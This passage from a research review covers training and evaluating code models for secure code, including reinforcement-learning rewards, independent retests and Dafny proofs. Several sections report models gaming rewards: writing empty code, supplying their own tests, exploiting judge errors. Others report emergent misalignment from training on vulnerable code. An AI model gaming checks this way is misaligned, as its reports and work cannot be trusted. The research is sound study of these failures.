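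Model size also seems to matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task. However, these checks used fixed prompts, and Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can appear on one set of prompts but not another.

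No developer of a secure-code method appears to have tested for emergent misalignment. SVEN and SafeCoder came out before it was discovered, but DeepGuard and SecVecCoder came out afterwards. These methods seem less likely to cause it than the training in Betley and colleagues' experiment, because SafeCoder and ProSec train models away from vulnerable code, and a developer who uses SVEN can discard the vulnerable prefix. SecVecCoder comes closest to the experiment because it trains a whole copy of the model on vulnerable code. It then subtracts what that copy learned, but how this affects the model's behaviour outside coding is unknown.

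Two existing results provide indirect evidence on the question. He et al. tested their models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which misaligned models do worse, and found that SafeCoder changed the scores by no more than three points. But their largest models had 7 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that a model trained with ProSec gave significantly more help with malicious requests than the other models in its comparison. This weaker tendency to refuse can occur without emergent misalignment, but tests of code alone would have missed it.

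Anyone who can insert insecure examples into the training data can also make a model more likely to write insecure code, an attack called data poisoning.

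## Reinforcement learning with security rewards

Fine-tuning trains a model on programs collected in advance. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes new programs throughout training, an automatic check gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training makes higher-scoring programs more likely. This suits security because it doesn't need correct solutions, which are scarce. But the model learns whatever raises the reward, including how to exploit the check's mistakes.

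### Learning from scored samples

In each training step, the model receives a programming task and writes several programs, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. The check gives each program a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make programs with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a model on mathematics. It compares each program with the others written for the same task. If the n programs in a group have rewards r₁ to rₙ, the *advantage* of program i is

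Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four programs receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one program had succeeded, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would have −0.58 each, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

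Every token in a program gets that program's advantage A. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the program. Training maximises the average over all tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. This limits how much a few lucky samples can change the model. Training usually adds a separate penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour.

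An older algorithm, PPO, uses the same clipped formula. It trains a second network to predict a program's reward, then compares the actual reward with that prediction rather than with the rewards of the program's group.

### Counting function and security together

An empty file has no vulnerabilities, so a reward for security alone invites the model to write nothing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, saw this happen in early experiments, where the model learned to produce empty code or comments. Their system, REAL, therefore uses a combined reward:

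r = α r_sec + (1 − α) r_func

Here r_sec is 1 if a flaw detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise, r_func is the share of functional tests the program passes, and α sets the balance between the two. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

Yao and colleagues also trained the model with each half of the reward alone. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, an open model from 2024, on 85 tasks that involve database queries.

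| Reward during training | Works | Is secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Functional tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Flaw detector only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Both | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Rewarding only functional correctness made the model's code far less secure than before training. Pasting a user's text straight into a database command is probably an easy way to pass the tests, and the reward didn't penalize it. The tasks were built to provoke SQL injection, so the effect on ordinary code would be smaller. Even so, the result shows that training on functional tests can remove secure coding habits a model already had.

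A weighted average still gives partial credit to a program that meets only one of the two goals. Suppose α is 0.5 and a group contains one program that works but is vulnerable and three that neither work nor are secure. The rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, so the vulnerable program gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like it. If the group also contains a program that works and is secure, that program gets the largest advantage. An averaged reward therefore works best when the model already writes some programs that meet both goals.

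The functional part of the reward can also be misleading. In one experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a model trained on programming puzzles could supply its own test function and was rewarded when its answers passed it. After 80 training steps, 24.2% of its answers passed that test but failed the real ones.

### Static analysers and trained detectors as judges

Published systems assess the security of generated code with a static analyser, a trained model or attacks on the running program. A proof checker can do this for models that write proofs.

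REAL's detector is a static analyser that covers 18 types of flaw. Like CodeQL, it traces a user's data to sensitive operations such as database commands. Yao and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to catch as many flaws as possible. This choice pushes the model towards code that is easy to verify as safe, much as a classic synthesiser can pick a program that is easy to prove correct.

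The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to write secure code before it learned to write working code. On one task, it first pasted the user's values into a database query, and the query's logic was also wrong. Later in training, it used placeholders for the values, but the logic was still wrong. By the end, the query was correct and the program converted the price limits to numbers before using them.

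On SecCodePLT+, a more varied set of tasks, REAL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's joint pass rate from 11% to 62%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions raised it to 46%. For the smallest model, fine-tuning did better, reaching 46% compared with 40% for REAL. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the smallest model's limited ability, since reinforcement learning needs some good attempts to build on.

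These security scores may be too high because the same detector supplied the reward and evaluated the results. The same problem affects a comparison in which Yao and colleagues replaced the detector with security tests during training. The model trained with those tests had a joint pass rate of only 32%, but the final evaluation still used the detector, which favoured the model trained on the detector's output.

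*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) also uses a static analyser, Bandit. Because good attempts are scarce, it gives partial credit to code that parses, runs or produces output. Bandit flagged nothing in the small evaluation, so the experiment provides no evidence on security.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that static analysers are poorly suited to scoring code during training because they cover a fixed list of flaws, often need code that compiles, and are slow when each training step produces thousands of programs. Their system, SecCoderX, scores code with a trained model instead.

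SecCoderX also turns datasets of vulnerable code into training tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro takes a vulnerable function and lists several kinds of software project where such code might occur. For each project, SecCoderX picks one of five programming languages at random and has a language model write a realistic request likely to lead to the same flaw. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of flaw.

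The judge is based on Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote explanations for code already labelled as vulnerable or secure. Each explanation describes what the code does, lists flaws it might have and checks for them one by one. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on these explanations, then used GRPO to reward it for correct verdicts. During SecCoderX's training, the judge receives the type of flaw each task was meant to provoke, so it doesn't have to search for every possible flaw.

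Across four test sets, the judge caught 81% of vulnerable programs, and 59% of its alarms were correct. Its overall score was slightly better than GPT-4.1's. But the vulnerable programs it misses, about a fifth of the total, receive the full security reward.

Writing functional tests for 24,000 tasks would be expensive, so SecCoderX checks only whether a program resembles the one that the model wrote for the same task before training. The reward is

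r = r_format + r_sec + r_len + r_sec · r_len · (1 + r_sim)

A correctly formatted answer has r_format = 1. The security score r_sec is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length score r_len is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The last term, r_sim, measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1.

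A secure program of similar length with r_sim = 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of similar length earns 2. An empty answer passes the security check, but it earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the model can't gain by writing nothing. However, the formula doesn't measure whether the code works, so a program that resembles a faulty original also gets a high reward.

Wu and colleagues report results as an *Effective Safety Rate*, which resembles the joint pass rate but gives partial credit to secure programs that only partly work. Relative to the untrained models, SecCoderX raised this rate by about 10%, while SafeCoder and ProSec, the fine-tuning methods described earlier, lowered it by between 14% and 54%. SecCoderX's absolute gains were modest, with the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rising from 32.5% to 35.8%.

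The gains were also smaller on the more reliable of the two benchmarks. Averaged over three models, the rate rose by 4.4 percentage points on CyberSecEval, which used an analyser to assess security and a language model to assess function, but by only 1.5 points on CWEval, which runs the code. For CodeLlama 7B, it fell by almost a point on CWEval. Still, SecCoderX mostly avoided the losses seen with SafeCoder and ProSec, which both lowered the rate on CWEval for all three models, in some cases by more than half.

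### Rewards for individual steps and tokens

A single reward for a whole program doesn't show the model which part caused the problem. If one missing check makes a 200-token program vulnerable, GRPO discourages all 200 tokens equally, including the correct ones.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a *process reward model*, which scores a program in steps as the model writes it. A step is roughly a block of code between blank lines. For each step t, the score is

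rₜ = P(safe) − P(vulnerable)

which ranges from −1 to 1. A sudden drop suggests that the latest step introduced a flaw. The training labels come from pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. In the vulnerable version, the steps that the fix changed count as vulnerable and the rest as secure, while every step in the fixed version counts as secure.

SecCodePRM scores a whole program by taking a weighted average of its step scores rₜ, with weights proportional to exp(−rₜ/τ), so that risky steps count for more. The constant τ sets how much more. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8, their ordinary average is 0.33, which looks fairly safe even though one step is dangerous. With τ = 1, the weighted average is −0.35.

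SecCodePRM classified 97% of programs correctly on one dataset of vulnerable and fixed pairs but 72% on another. Yu and colleagues left out two datasets in which vulnerable programs were up to three times as long as secure ones, because a model could have learned to judge by length. Other shortcuts are harder to spot than length. Yu and colleagues used SecCodePRM to find flaws and to choose among candidate programs. They also suggested using it as a reward but didn't test this.

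*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards individual tokens. Its training data comes from Vul2Safe, a process in which the model DeepSeek-R1 repairs real vulnerable functions and reviews its own repairs over several rounds. CodeQL and human spot checks filter the results. DeepSeek-R1 also writes realistic requests that could have led to each flaw. The resulting dataset, PrimeVul+, has 2,500 tasks that increase in difficulty from detecting flaws to repairing them to writing secure code.

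Their training method, SRCode, uses the first two kinds of task for fine-tuning and the third for reinforcement learning with PPO. A much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, marks the tokens that implement a security measure, such as a bounds check, and SRCode adds 0.2 to the reward for each of them. If the teacher finds a vulnerability anywhere in the program, SRCode divides a penalty equally among all the tokens. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because a vulnerability is often something missing, which no single token can represent.

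The main evidence for token-level rewards is an ablation experiment, which tested the method with parts of it removed. The scores are joint pass rates for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on CWEval's C and C++ tasks.

| Training | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| PPO only | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token-level rewards | 38.5% |

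PPO lowered the score unless it included token-level rewards. In one task, the program had to return −1 if a user asked for an invalid position in an array. The code from the model trained with ordinary PPO checked the position but shut down the program if it was invalid, so any user could have stopped the service. The code from the SRCode model returned −1.

These differences amount to only a few tasks. The scores are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the rise from 28.9% to 38.5% would be five tasks. In Python, which wasn't the focus of the training, the rate rose from 45.0% to 54.2%. A model could collect more token rewards by adding unnecessary checks, although SRCode didn't lower scores on two general programming benchmarks. The teacher also limits what the model can learn, because a defence that the teacher doesn't recognise earns no extra reward.

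*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes a related approach that doesn't use a teacher. It treats a program as a path through a tree of choices and trains the model to prefer the secure path over insecure branches that the model itself generated.

### Six rewards in the same training set-up

The studies above use different models, tasks and tests, so their results don't show which reward is best. Le and colleagues compared three rewards directly: REAL's detector, SecCodePRM and their own system, FALCON, which attacks a program and judges the recorded behaviour. They also tried each pair of rewards, averaging the two security scores.

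The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B with GRPO on the 655 training tasks in SecCodePLT+, with the models writing eight programs per task. Half of each reward was the share of functional tests passed, and the other half was the security score. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds. They scored the trained models on 164 unseen tasks with the dataset's own functional and security tests, which none of the rewards used.

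Le and colleagues made FALCON more lenient for training. It uses only the crash check and the fixed rules, without the language-model judge. A program loses its security reward only if an attack visibly succeeds, so it keeps the reward when the evidence is unclear or no attack was valid. They accepted that this would miss some flaws, because repeated false alarms would teach the model to write overcautious code that doesn't work. To save time, they had Qwen3-8B write the attacks for each task once, before training began.

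| Security reward | Joint pass rate, 3B | Joint pass rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |

On the unseen tasks, the best reward function led the worst by 28 percentage points at 3B and 23 at 7B. Training reward alone would have made all 12 combinations of reward function and model size look successful, because it rose steadily in every one.

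The weaker rewards still helped the 7B model. In Yao and colleagues' study, the untrained model passed the functional tests on only 30% of SecCodePLT+ tasks, so its joint pass rate was at most 30%. Training with REAL's detector raised the joint pass rate to 57%, which suggests that much of the improvement Yao and colleagues reported was real, even though they measured it with the same detector.

Adding FALCON to either REAL or SecCodePRM helped at both model sizes, but combining REAL with SecCodePRM didn't. REAL and SecCodePRM both score the source code without running it, so they may make some of the same mistakes. FALCON instead misses a flaw when none of its attacks triggers it, and a source-based score can still discourage that flaw. The best combination differs between the two model sizes, so the results don't establish whether REAL or SecCodePRM is better to combine with FALCON.

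As in the repair experiments, the final tests may favour FALCON somewhat because they also run the code. Another weakness, which Le and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same attacks are reused throughout training, so a model could learn to write code that withstands only those attacks. The high scores on unseen tasks suggest that the models learned more than that.

### How a reward stops measuring security

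At 3B parameters, the models trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone eventually got worse on the unseen tasks while their training rewards kept rising. This is over-optimisation, which results from how reinforcement learning selects programs.

For the file server from the first section, a static analyser might accept any comparison with the public folder's name as a safeguard. Early in training, most of the model's programs have no check. A few have a sound check, and a few have a faulty one that lets visitors into a neighbouring folder with a similar name. Both kinds of check get the same reward, so training makes both more common. The model improves because either check is better than none.

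Once nearly every program has some check, the analyser can no longer distinguish secure programs from insecure ones. If the faulty check is shorter or less likely to break a functional test than the sound one, it earns a slightly higher total reward. The model then shifts to the faulty check, and its programs become less secure even as its reward rises.

Training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so an error that affects only a few programs at the start can matter a great deal by the end. A detector's accuracy on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. SecCodePRM did very well on some datasets of vulnerable code, yet it was the weakest of the six rewards at both model sizes.

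False alarms teach the model to avoid correct code. FALCON's training rules reduce this problem because the model loses a security reward only when a violation is observed. Models trained with FALCON also stayed closer to their original behaviour, which is consistent with having fewer errors to exploit but doesn't prove it.

A developer can detect over-optimisation by regularly testing the model with a check that is not part of the reward, and can stop training when the score on that check begins to fall. This works only if the check catches flaws that the reward misses.

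### What the large laboratories disclose

The large AI laboratories have published little about whether they reward their models for writing secure code. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) says the company trained this coding model on real software tasks, including proposing changes to projects, reviewing code and building user interfaces. The card doesn't list security among its examples.

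The safety training that OpenAI describes for its coding models mostly limits what the models will do for an attacker. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) mentions training against harmful tasks and against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of the model. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes new training that makes the model harder to trick into breaking its rules, and stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. A model with these protections may still write vulnerable code.

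AI labs may reward secure code without saying so. A model's security scores can't show whether they do, because better general training could also make its code more secure.

Most published experiments use small open models. The models in this section that were trained with a security reward had at most 7 billion parameters, and many date from 2023 or 2024. One likely reason is that small models need less compute. Quan and colleagues used only about 60 GPU hours for all their training and testing. These models also had much more room to improve than current ones. The best SRCode model reached joint pass rates of 38.5% and 54.2% on the parts of CWEval that Quan and colleagues used, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.2% on CWEval with a plain prompt. A stronger model would produce more good programs for the training to reinforce, but it might also be better at finding the judge's mistakes.

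## Retesting the published methods

Most of the gains described so far were measured by the people who designed the method, on tasks and checks of their own choosing. When other researchers repeated the measurements, most of the gains shrank and some vanished. Their work suggests three tests for anyone deciding whether to buy or publish such a method:

1. Score function and security on the same programs.
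2. Judge security with more than one detector, including one that played no part in the method.
3. Reword the tasks and measure again.

### Function and security on the same programs

SVEN, which steers a model with a trained prefix, raised security by 33 percentage points in its designers' own tests. Fu and colleagues retested it with the same model, CodeGen 2.7B, on the CodeGuard+ tasks. On SVEN's own security measure, the model scored 71.9% with the prefix and 53.7% without it, a gain of 18 points, or just over half the original gain. When programs also had to pass functional tests, the pass rate was 29.1% with the prefix and 26.1% without it, a gain of only 3 points.

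SVEN's measure discards duplicates and programs that don't compile, then takes the share of the remaining programs that are secure. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, it scores 50%, though a developer would get the secure program one time in ten. The measure also counts code that does nothing as secure, as it did when the model with the prefix wrote only comments for a task that involved contacting a web address.

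*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) ran a larger retest of SVEN, SafeCoder, Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, and PromSec. PromSec, a 2024 method, rewrites the prompt. The analyser Bandit checks the model's code, a neural network generates a repaired version, and the model turns that version into a new prompt. This repeats until Bandit reports no issues or the method reaches its round limit.

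Dai and colleagues applied the methods to five small open models, and also applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, and 1,201 from the security benchmark SecCodePLT. SecCodePLT had no usable functional tests, so they had a language model write test inputs and ran the reference solutions on them to get the expected outputs. A program counted as secure only if none of the three analysers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, reported a problem.

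Most of the methods lowered the joint pass rate on BigCodeBench. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model its designers had used, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%, but it lowered the share that worked from 51% to 32% and the joint pass rate from 32% to 24%. Constrained decoding did best, with clear gains for CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had an advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints to match the flaws that the analysers had found in the unmodified model's code.

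On the security tasks, almost nothing improved the joint pass rate. This is weaker evidence, because even GPT-4o passed the functional tests on only 8.7% of them. Yao and colleagues reported 30% for a much smaller model on a dataset of the same name, so the prompts or tests probably differed, and the tasks' difficulty may not be the only reason for the low scores.

### Security gained by deleting code

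Dai and colleagues also tracked how the methods changed individual programs. The clearest case is DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench. The percentages in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), an earlier version of the study, imply that the unmodified model wrote 146 programs that worked but had a security flaw. The table shows how many of these each method changed so that they passed the analysers but no longer worked.

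| Method | Passed the analysers but stopped working | Of these, flawed code simply deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |

In one of the deletions, the task was to create files containing random digits. The new version kept the imports and the function's opening line but dropped the code that created the files. Some of SVEN's other failures were nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over. Five of SafeCoder's 20 programs were insecure, with flaws that all three analysers had missed.

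These counts include only losses, and so does the study's most striking claim, that the methods broke up to 84% of the programs a model had previously got right. A method can also fix programs that didn't work before. Constrained decoding broke 88 of the 222 programs that DeepSeek-Coder had written both correctly and securely, yet the joint pass rate hardly changed (p = 0.95), so the method must have made about as many other programs both correct and secure. The joint pass rate is the fairer measure because it counts changes in both directions.

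Security training seems to harm stronger models less. *SoK* retested SafeCoder and PurpCode, a method based on reinforcement learning, on Qwen2.5-14B. On CWEval, the joint pass rate was 41.2% for the unmodified model, 40.3% with SafeCoder (one task fewer) and 30.3% with PurpCode. On BaxBench, the rates were 3.8%, 8.4% and 4.6%, in the same order. SafeCoder did not cause the heavy losses that Peng and colleagues measured with CodeLlama, but it didn't help on CWEval's small functions either. In the same study, adding a security reminder to the prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's score on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3% without any training.

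### How far the detectors disagree

In Dai and colleagues' study, CodeQL passed nearly every program, including those from the unmodified models, so it could hardly have detected an improvement. CodeQL passed 99% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for BigCodeBench after SafeCoder training, while Bandit passed 75% and Bearer 65%.

To find out which tool was right, Dai and colleagues inspected a sample of programs by hand and compared their findings with the output of the three analysers and two language models. The published counts cover 21 vulnerable and 21 secure programs.

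| Detector | Vulnerable programs caught | Secure programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts gave no information about which ones were vulnerable, and Qwen's gave little. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge better. Combining the three analysers has limited benefit because at least 7 of the 21 vulnerable programs passed all of them. Even if no two analysers caught the same program, they caught at most 14 in total. Adding a second analyser is therefore a poor substitute for tests that attack the running program.

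An analyser can fail to trace a user's data for incidental reasons. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a short paper for an AAAI symposium, gives an example from SVEN in which the program rebuilds a Python object from data a visitor sent, which lets the visitor run code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the flaw, but CodeQL missed it because it did not follow the data through a block of error-handling code.

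Test results for a method are least trustworthy when they come from the same detector that guided it. On the SecCodePLT tasks, PromSec appeared to make code from DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral more secure when Bandit checked it, but less secure when Bearer did. This is probably because PromSec keeps revising until Bandit reports no problems.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* measured this effect in November 2026 with newer models. It tested four ways of feeding analyser reports to each of three models on RiskyPy, a set of Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When GPT-5.1 judged security instead, the share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The better of the two raised it from 52.5% to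 66.2%, while having the model criticise its own code without an analyser reached 63.5%.

RiskyPy is the most favourable setting for an analyser. On SecEvalPlus, where tests determine whether a program is secure, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so a method guided by these tools could do nothing about the rest.

Human labels aren't fully reliable either. Two experts labelled the same 50 RiskyPy programs, using the same definition of "secure", and agreed on only 33. They disagreed mostly because one was stricter, calling 17 programs secure while the other called 30 secure. A security rate based on human labels therefore depends partly on who labelled the programs.

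### Changing the prompt

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested how much SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec depend on the wording of a request, since developers won't word requests the way benchmarks do. They kept each task the same but changed the text around it. Some changes were innocent, such as phrasing a comment as a beginner's question or removing most of the comments. Others were hostile, such as reversing the security advice in a comment. For PromSec, which repairs existing code, they also added misleading comments and irrelevant code.

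Tessa and colleagues first scored each method on its own measure of security. Reversed advice lowered SVEN's score from 93.7% to about 81% and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 80.6%. Informal questions lowered them by about 9 and 3 points, respectively. If the unprotected model had stayed near the 59% that SVEN's designers reported, SVEN would have kept around three-fifths of its advantage even under reversed advice. The true share is unknown because they didn't test an unprotected model on the altered prompts, and it might have done worse too.

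PromSec's score rose under every change, from 88% to as much as 98%. But the score was measured with Bandit, and PromSec is designed to produce code that passes Bandit's checks.

Tessa and colleagues then ran all three methods on the same benchmark, CodeSecEval, and tested the generated code for both function and security. The last three columns give the rate at which the code passed both kinds of test.

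| Method | Passed by CodeQL, original prompt | Original prompt | Reversed advice | Informal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

SVEN and PromSec lost about 60% to 80% of their usable programs. SafeCoder produced few usable programs to begin with, and it returned no code for more than half of the informal questions. The informal questions are a fairer test than the reversed advice, because a model that follows reversed advice is partly just doing what it was told.

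The audit's headline joint rates, 3% to 17% under altered prompts, are based on a "consensus" that supposedly requires every analyser and every test to agree. Several of these rates are higher than the rate for the tests alone, which is impossible if the tests are part of the consensus, so the table above uses the test-only rates. The audit also claims, and Kadam repeats, that analysers overstate security 7 to 21 times. That factor is CodeQL's pass rate divided by the joint pass rate, so it counts broken code as well as missed flaws. The joint comparison includes no unprotected model, so it can't show whether the methods helped. CodeGen and CodeLlama are weak models that would have failed many of these tasks anyway.

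### Which problems the 2026 methods have fixed

The symposium paper raises further concerns, which it argues for but doesn't measure. One is that the methods' results can't be compared. The SVEN study used its own scenarios and CodeQL, while the PromSec study used Bandit and a Java analyser on different data, so a score of 80% in one would not be equivalent to 80% in the other.

This has improved. Al Mamun and Uddin treat the joint pass rate as their main result, as do Liang and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues also report it. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* explains why it matters even when a model gets several attempts, since the model may produce working code in one attempt and secure code in another without ever producing code that is both. Many of the 2026 methods are also tested on the same benchmark, CWEval, although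 some researchers use only part of it, and a single task out of 119 changes the score by almost a percentage point.

Fewer evaluations use an independent detector. Wang and colleagues report a joint score but use only CodeQL to decide which programs are secure. Even fewer evaluations reword the task descriptions. CWEval has one description per task, so a good score on it is no evidence that a method can handle a reworded description.

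Models may also have seen the test tasks in training, a problem known as contamination. This is more likely with a shared public benchmark such as CWEval, which has been online since January 2025 and is older than most current models. Contamination mainly inflates absolute scores, such as the 81% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It matters less when researchers compare the same model with and without a method, because any contamination would affect both scores. It also doesn't explain the poor results in the retests, because it would have raised those scores.

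The symposium paper also warns that training on model-written data can make models drift away from real code. The 2026 methods have, if anything, increased this risk, because SecCoderX trains on tasks written by language models and SRCode trains on repairs by DeepSeek-R1. A collapse seems unlikely, since drift is best known from models trained on their own output over many generations, and these methods train on model-written data only once. A more immediate danger is that a "repaired" example passes the filter but no longer does what the original did. Training on such examples would teach a model to delete code. Running functional tests on the training data could prevent this.

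The last concern still applies to methods that change a model's weights. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

### Reading a results table

Suppose a company advertises a fine-tuned coding model with these invented results:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeQL, 100 security tasks) | 60% | 90% |
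| Working code (164 general programming tasks) | 70% | 71% |

It looks as if security has improved by 30 points at no cost. But the two rows describe different programs, and the small print says that CodeQL also selected the training data. Each task has only one wording. A reviewer therefore reruns the 100 security tasks and adds one requirement at a time:

| Programs out of 100 that meet the requirements | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
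|---|---|---|
| CodeQL reports no flaw | 60 | 90 |
| The functional tests also pass | 40 | 42 |
| Known attacks also fail | 31 | 29 |
| All of this still holds after rewording the task | 27 | 20 |

The fine-tuned model wrote 30 more programs rated secure than the original model did, but only two more that also pass the functional tests. Of its 90 programs rated secure, 48 don't work, compared with 20 of the original model's 60. The second row of the company's table couldn't show this problem, because general programming tasks seldom call for the risky operations that the model has learned to leave out.

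The attacks then succeed against 13 of the fine-tuned model's 42 remaining programs and 9 of the original's 40. One would expect this if the training had taught the model to avoid the patterns CodeQL looks for more than the flaws themselves. Rewording the tasks lowers the original model's count by four more programs and the fine-tuned model's by a further nine, so some of the fine-tuned model's new behaviour probably depended on how the tasks were phrased.

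With only 100 tasks, a final difference of seven programs could be due to chance, so the reviewer can't conclude that fine-tuning made the model worse. But the company no longer has evidence that fine-tuning helped.

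## Having a model write code and its proof

Analysers, attack tests and trained judges can all pass an insecure program. A stronger option is to give a model a formal specification and have it write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this *vericoding* in *A benchmark for vericoding*.

### A Dafny program, line by line

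Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n:

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * total == n * (n + 1)
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant 2 * total == k * (k + 1)
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that n isn't negative. The verifier assumes this when it checks the method, and has to prove it about the number passed in wherever the method is called. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that twice the total equals n(n + 1). Those two lines are the specification. The loop is ordinary code that counts k up to n and adds each value to the total.

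The two `invariant` lines exist only for the proof. A *loop invariant* is a statement that holds when the loop starts and after every iteration. Because n can be any size, Dafny considers one arbitrary iteration rather than following the loop through each one. The invariants are all it can assume about the earlier iterations.

From this text Dafny derives *proof obligations*, statements that together imply that the program meets its specification:

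- At the start, k and the total are both 0. The invariants become 0 ≤ n, which follows from the precondition, and 2 · 0 = 0 · 1.
- In each round, k is less than n at first, so k + 1 is at most n. Twice the new total is k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2), as the second invariant requires.
- When the loop ends, k is neither less than n nor more than n. It therefore equals n, and the second invariant turns into the postcondition.
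- The loop does end, because n − k shrinks by one each round and can't fall below zero.

Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe how Dafny does this mechanically. It works backwards through the code S from the postcondition Q to the *weakest precondition* wp(S, Q), the least that must be true beforehand for S to finish with Q true. If P is the stated precondition, the formula left to prove is

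P ⇒ wp(S, Q)

Dafny sends this formula to Z3, an *SMT solver*, which is a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be true. If Z3 shows that no values make the formula false, Dafny accepts the program.

Suppose a model swaps the two lines inside the loop, so the program adds k before increasing it. Dafny then reports that the second invariant might not hold after an iteration and gives the line number. For some failures, it can also produce concrete values that violate the condition.

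Verification can fail even when the code is correct. If the model writes the loop correctly but omits the second invariant, Dafny reports that the postcondition might not hold, because only that invariant connects the total with k. The model has to work out whether to change the code or add a hint.

### Solvers and written-out proofs

Verus verifies Rust code in roughly the way Dafny verifies code in its own language, using a solver for most of the proving. A major difference is that Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, while Rust programs usually store numbers in a fixed number of bits. In a signed 32-bit number, the sum above fits only while n is at most 65,535, so Verus would reject the same loop unless the precondition capped n or the code handled larger values. Checking for overflow makes programs harder to verify, but the result is more useful for security because attackers can exploit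 overflows.

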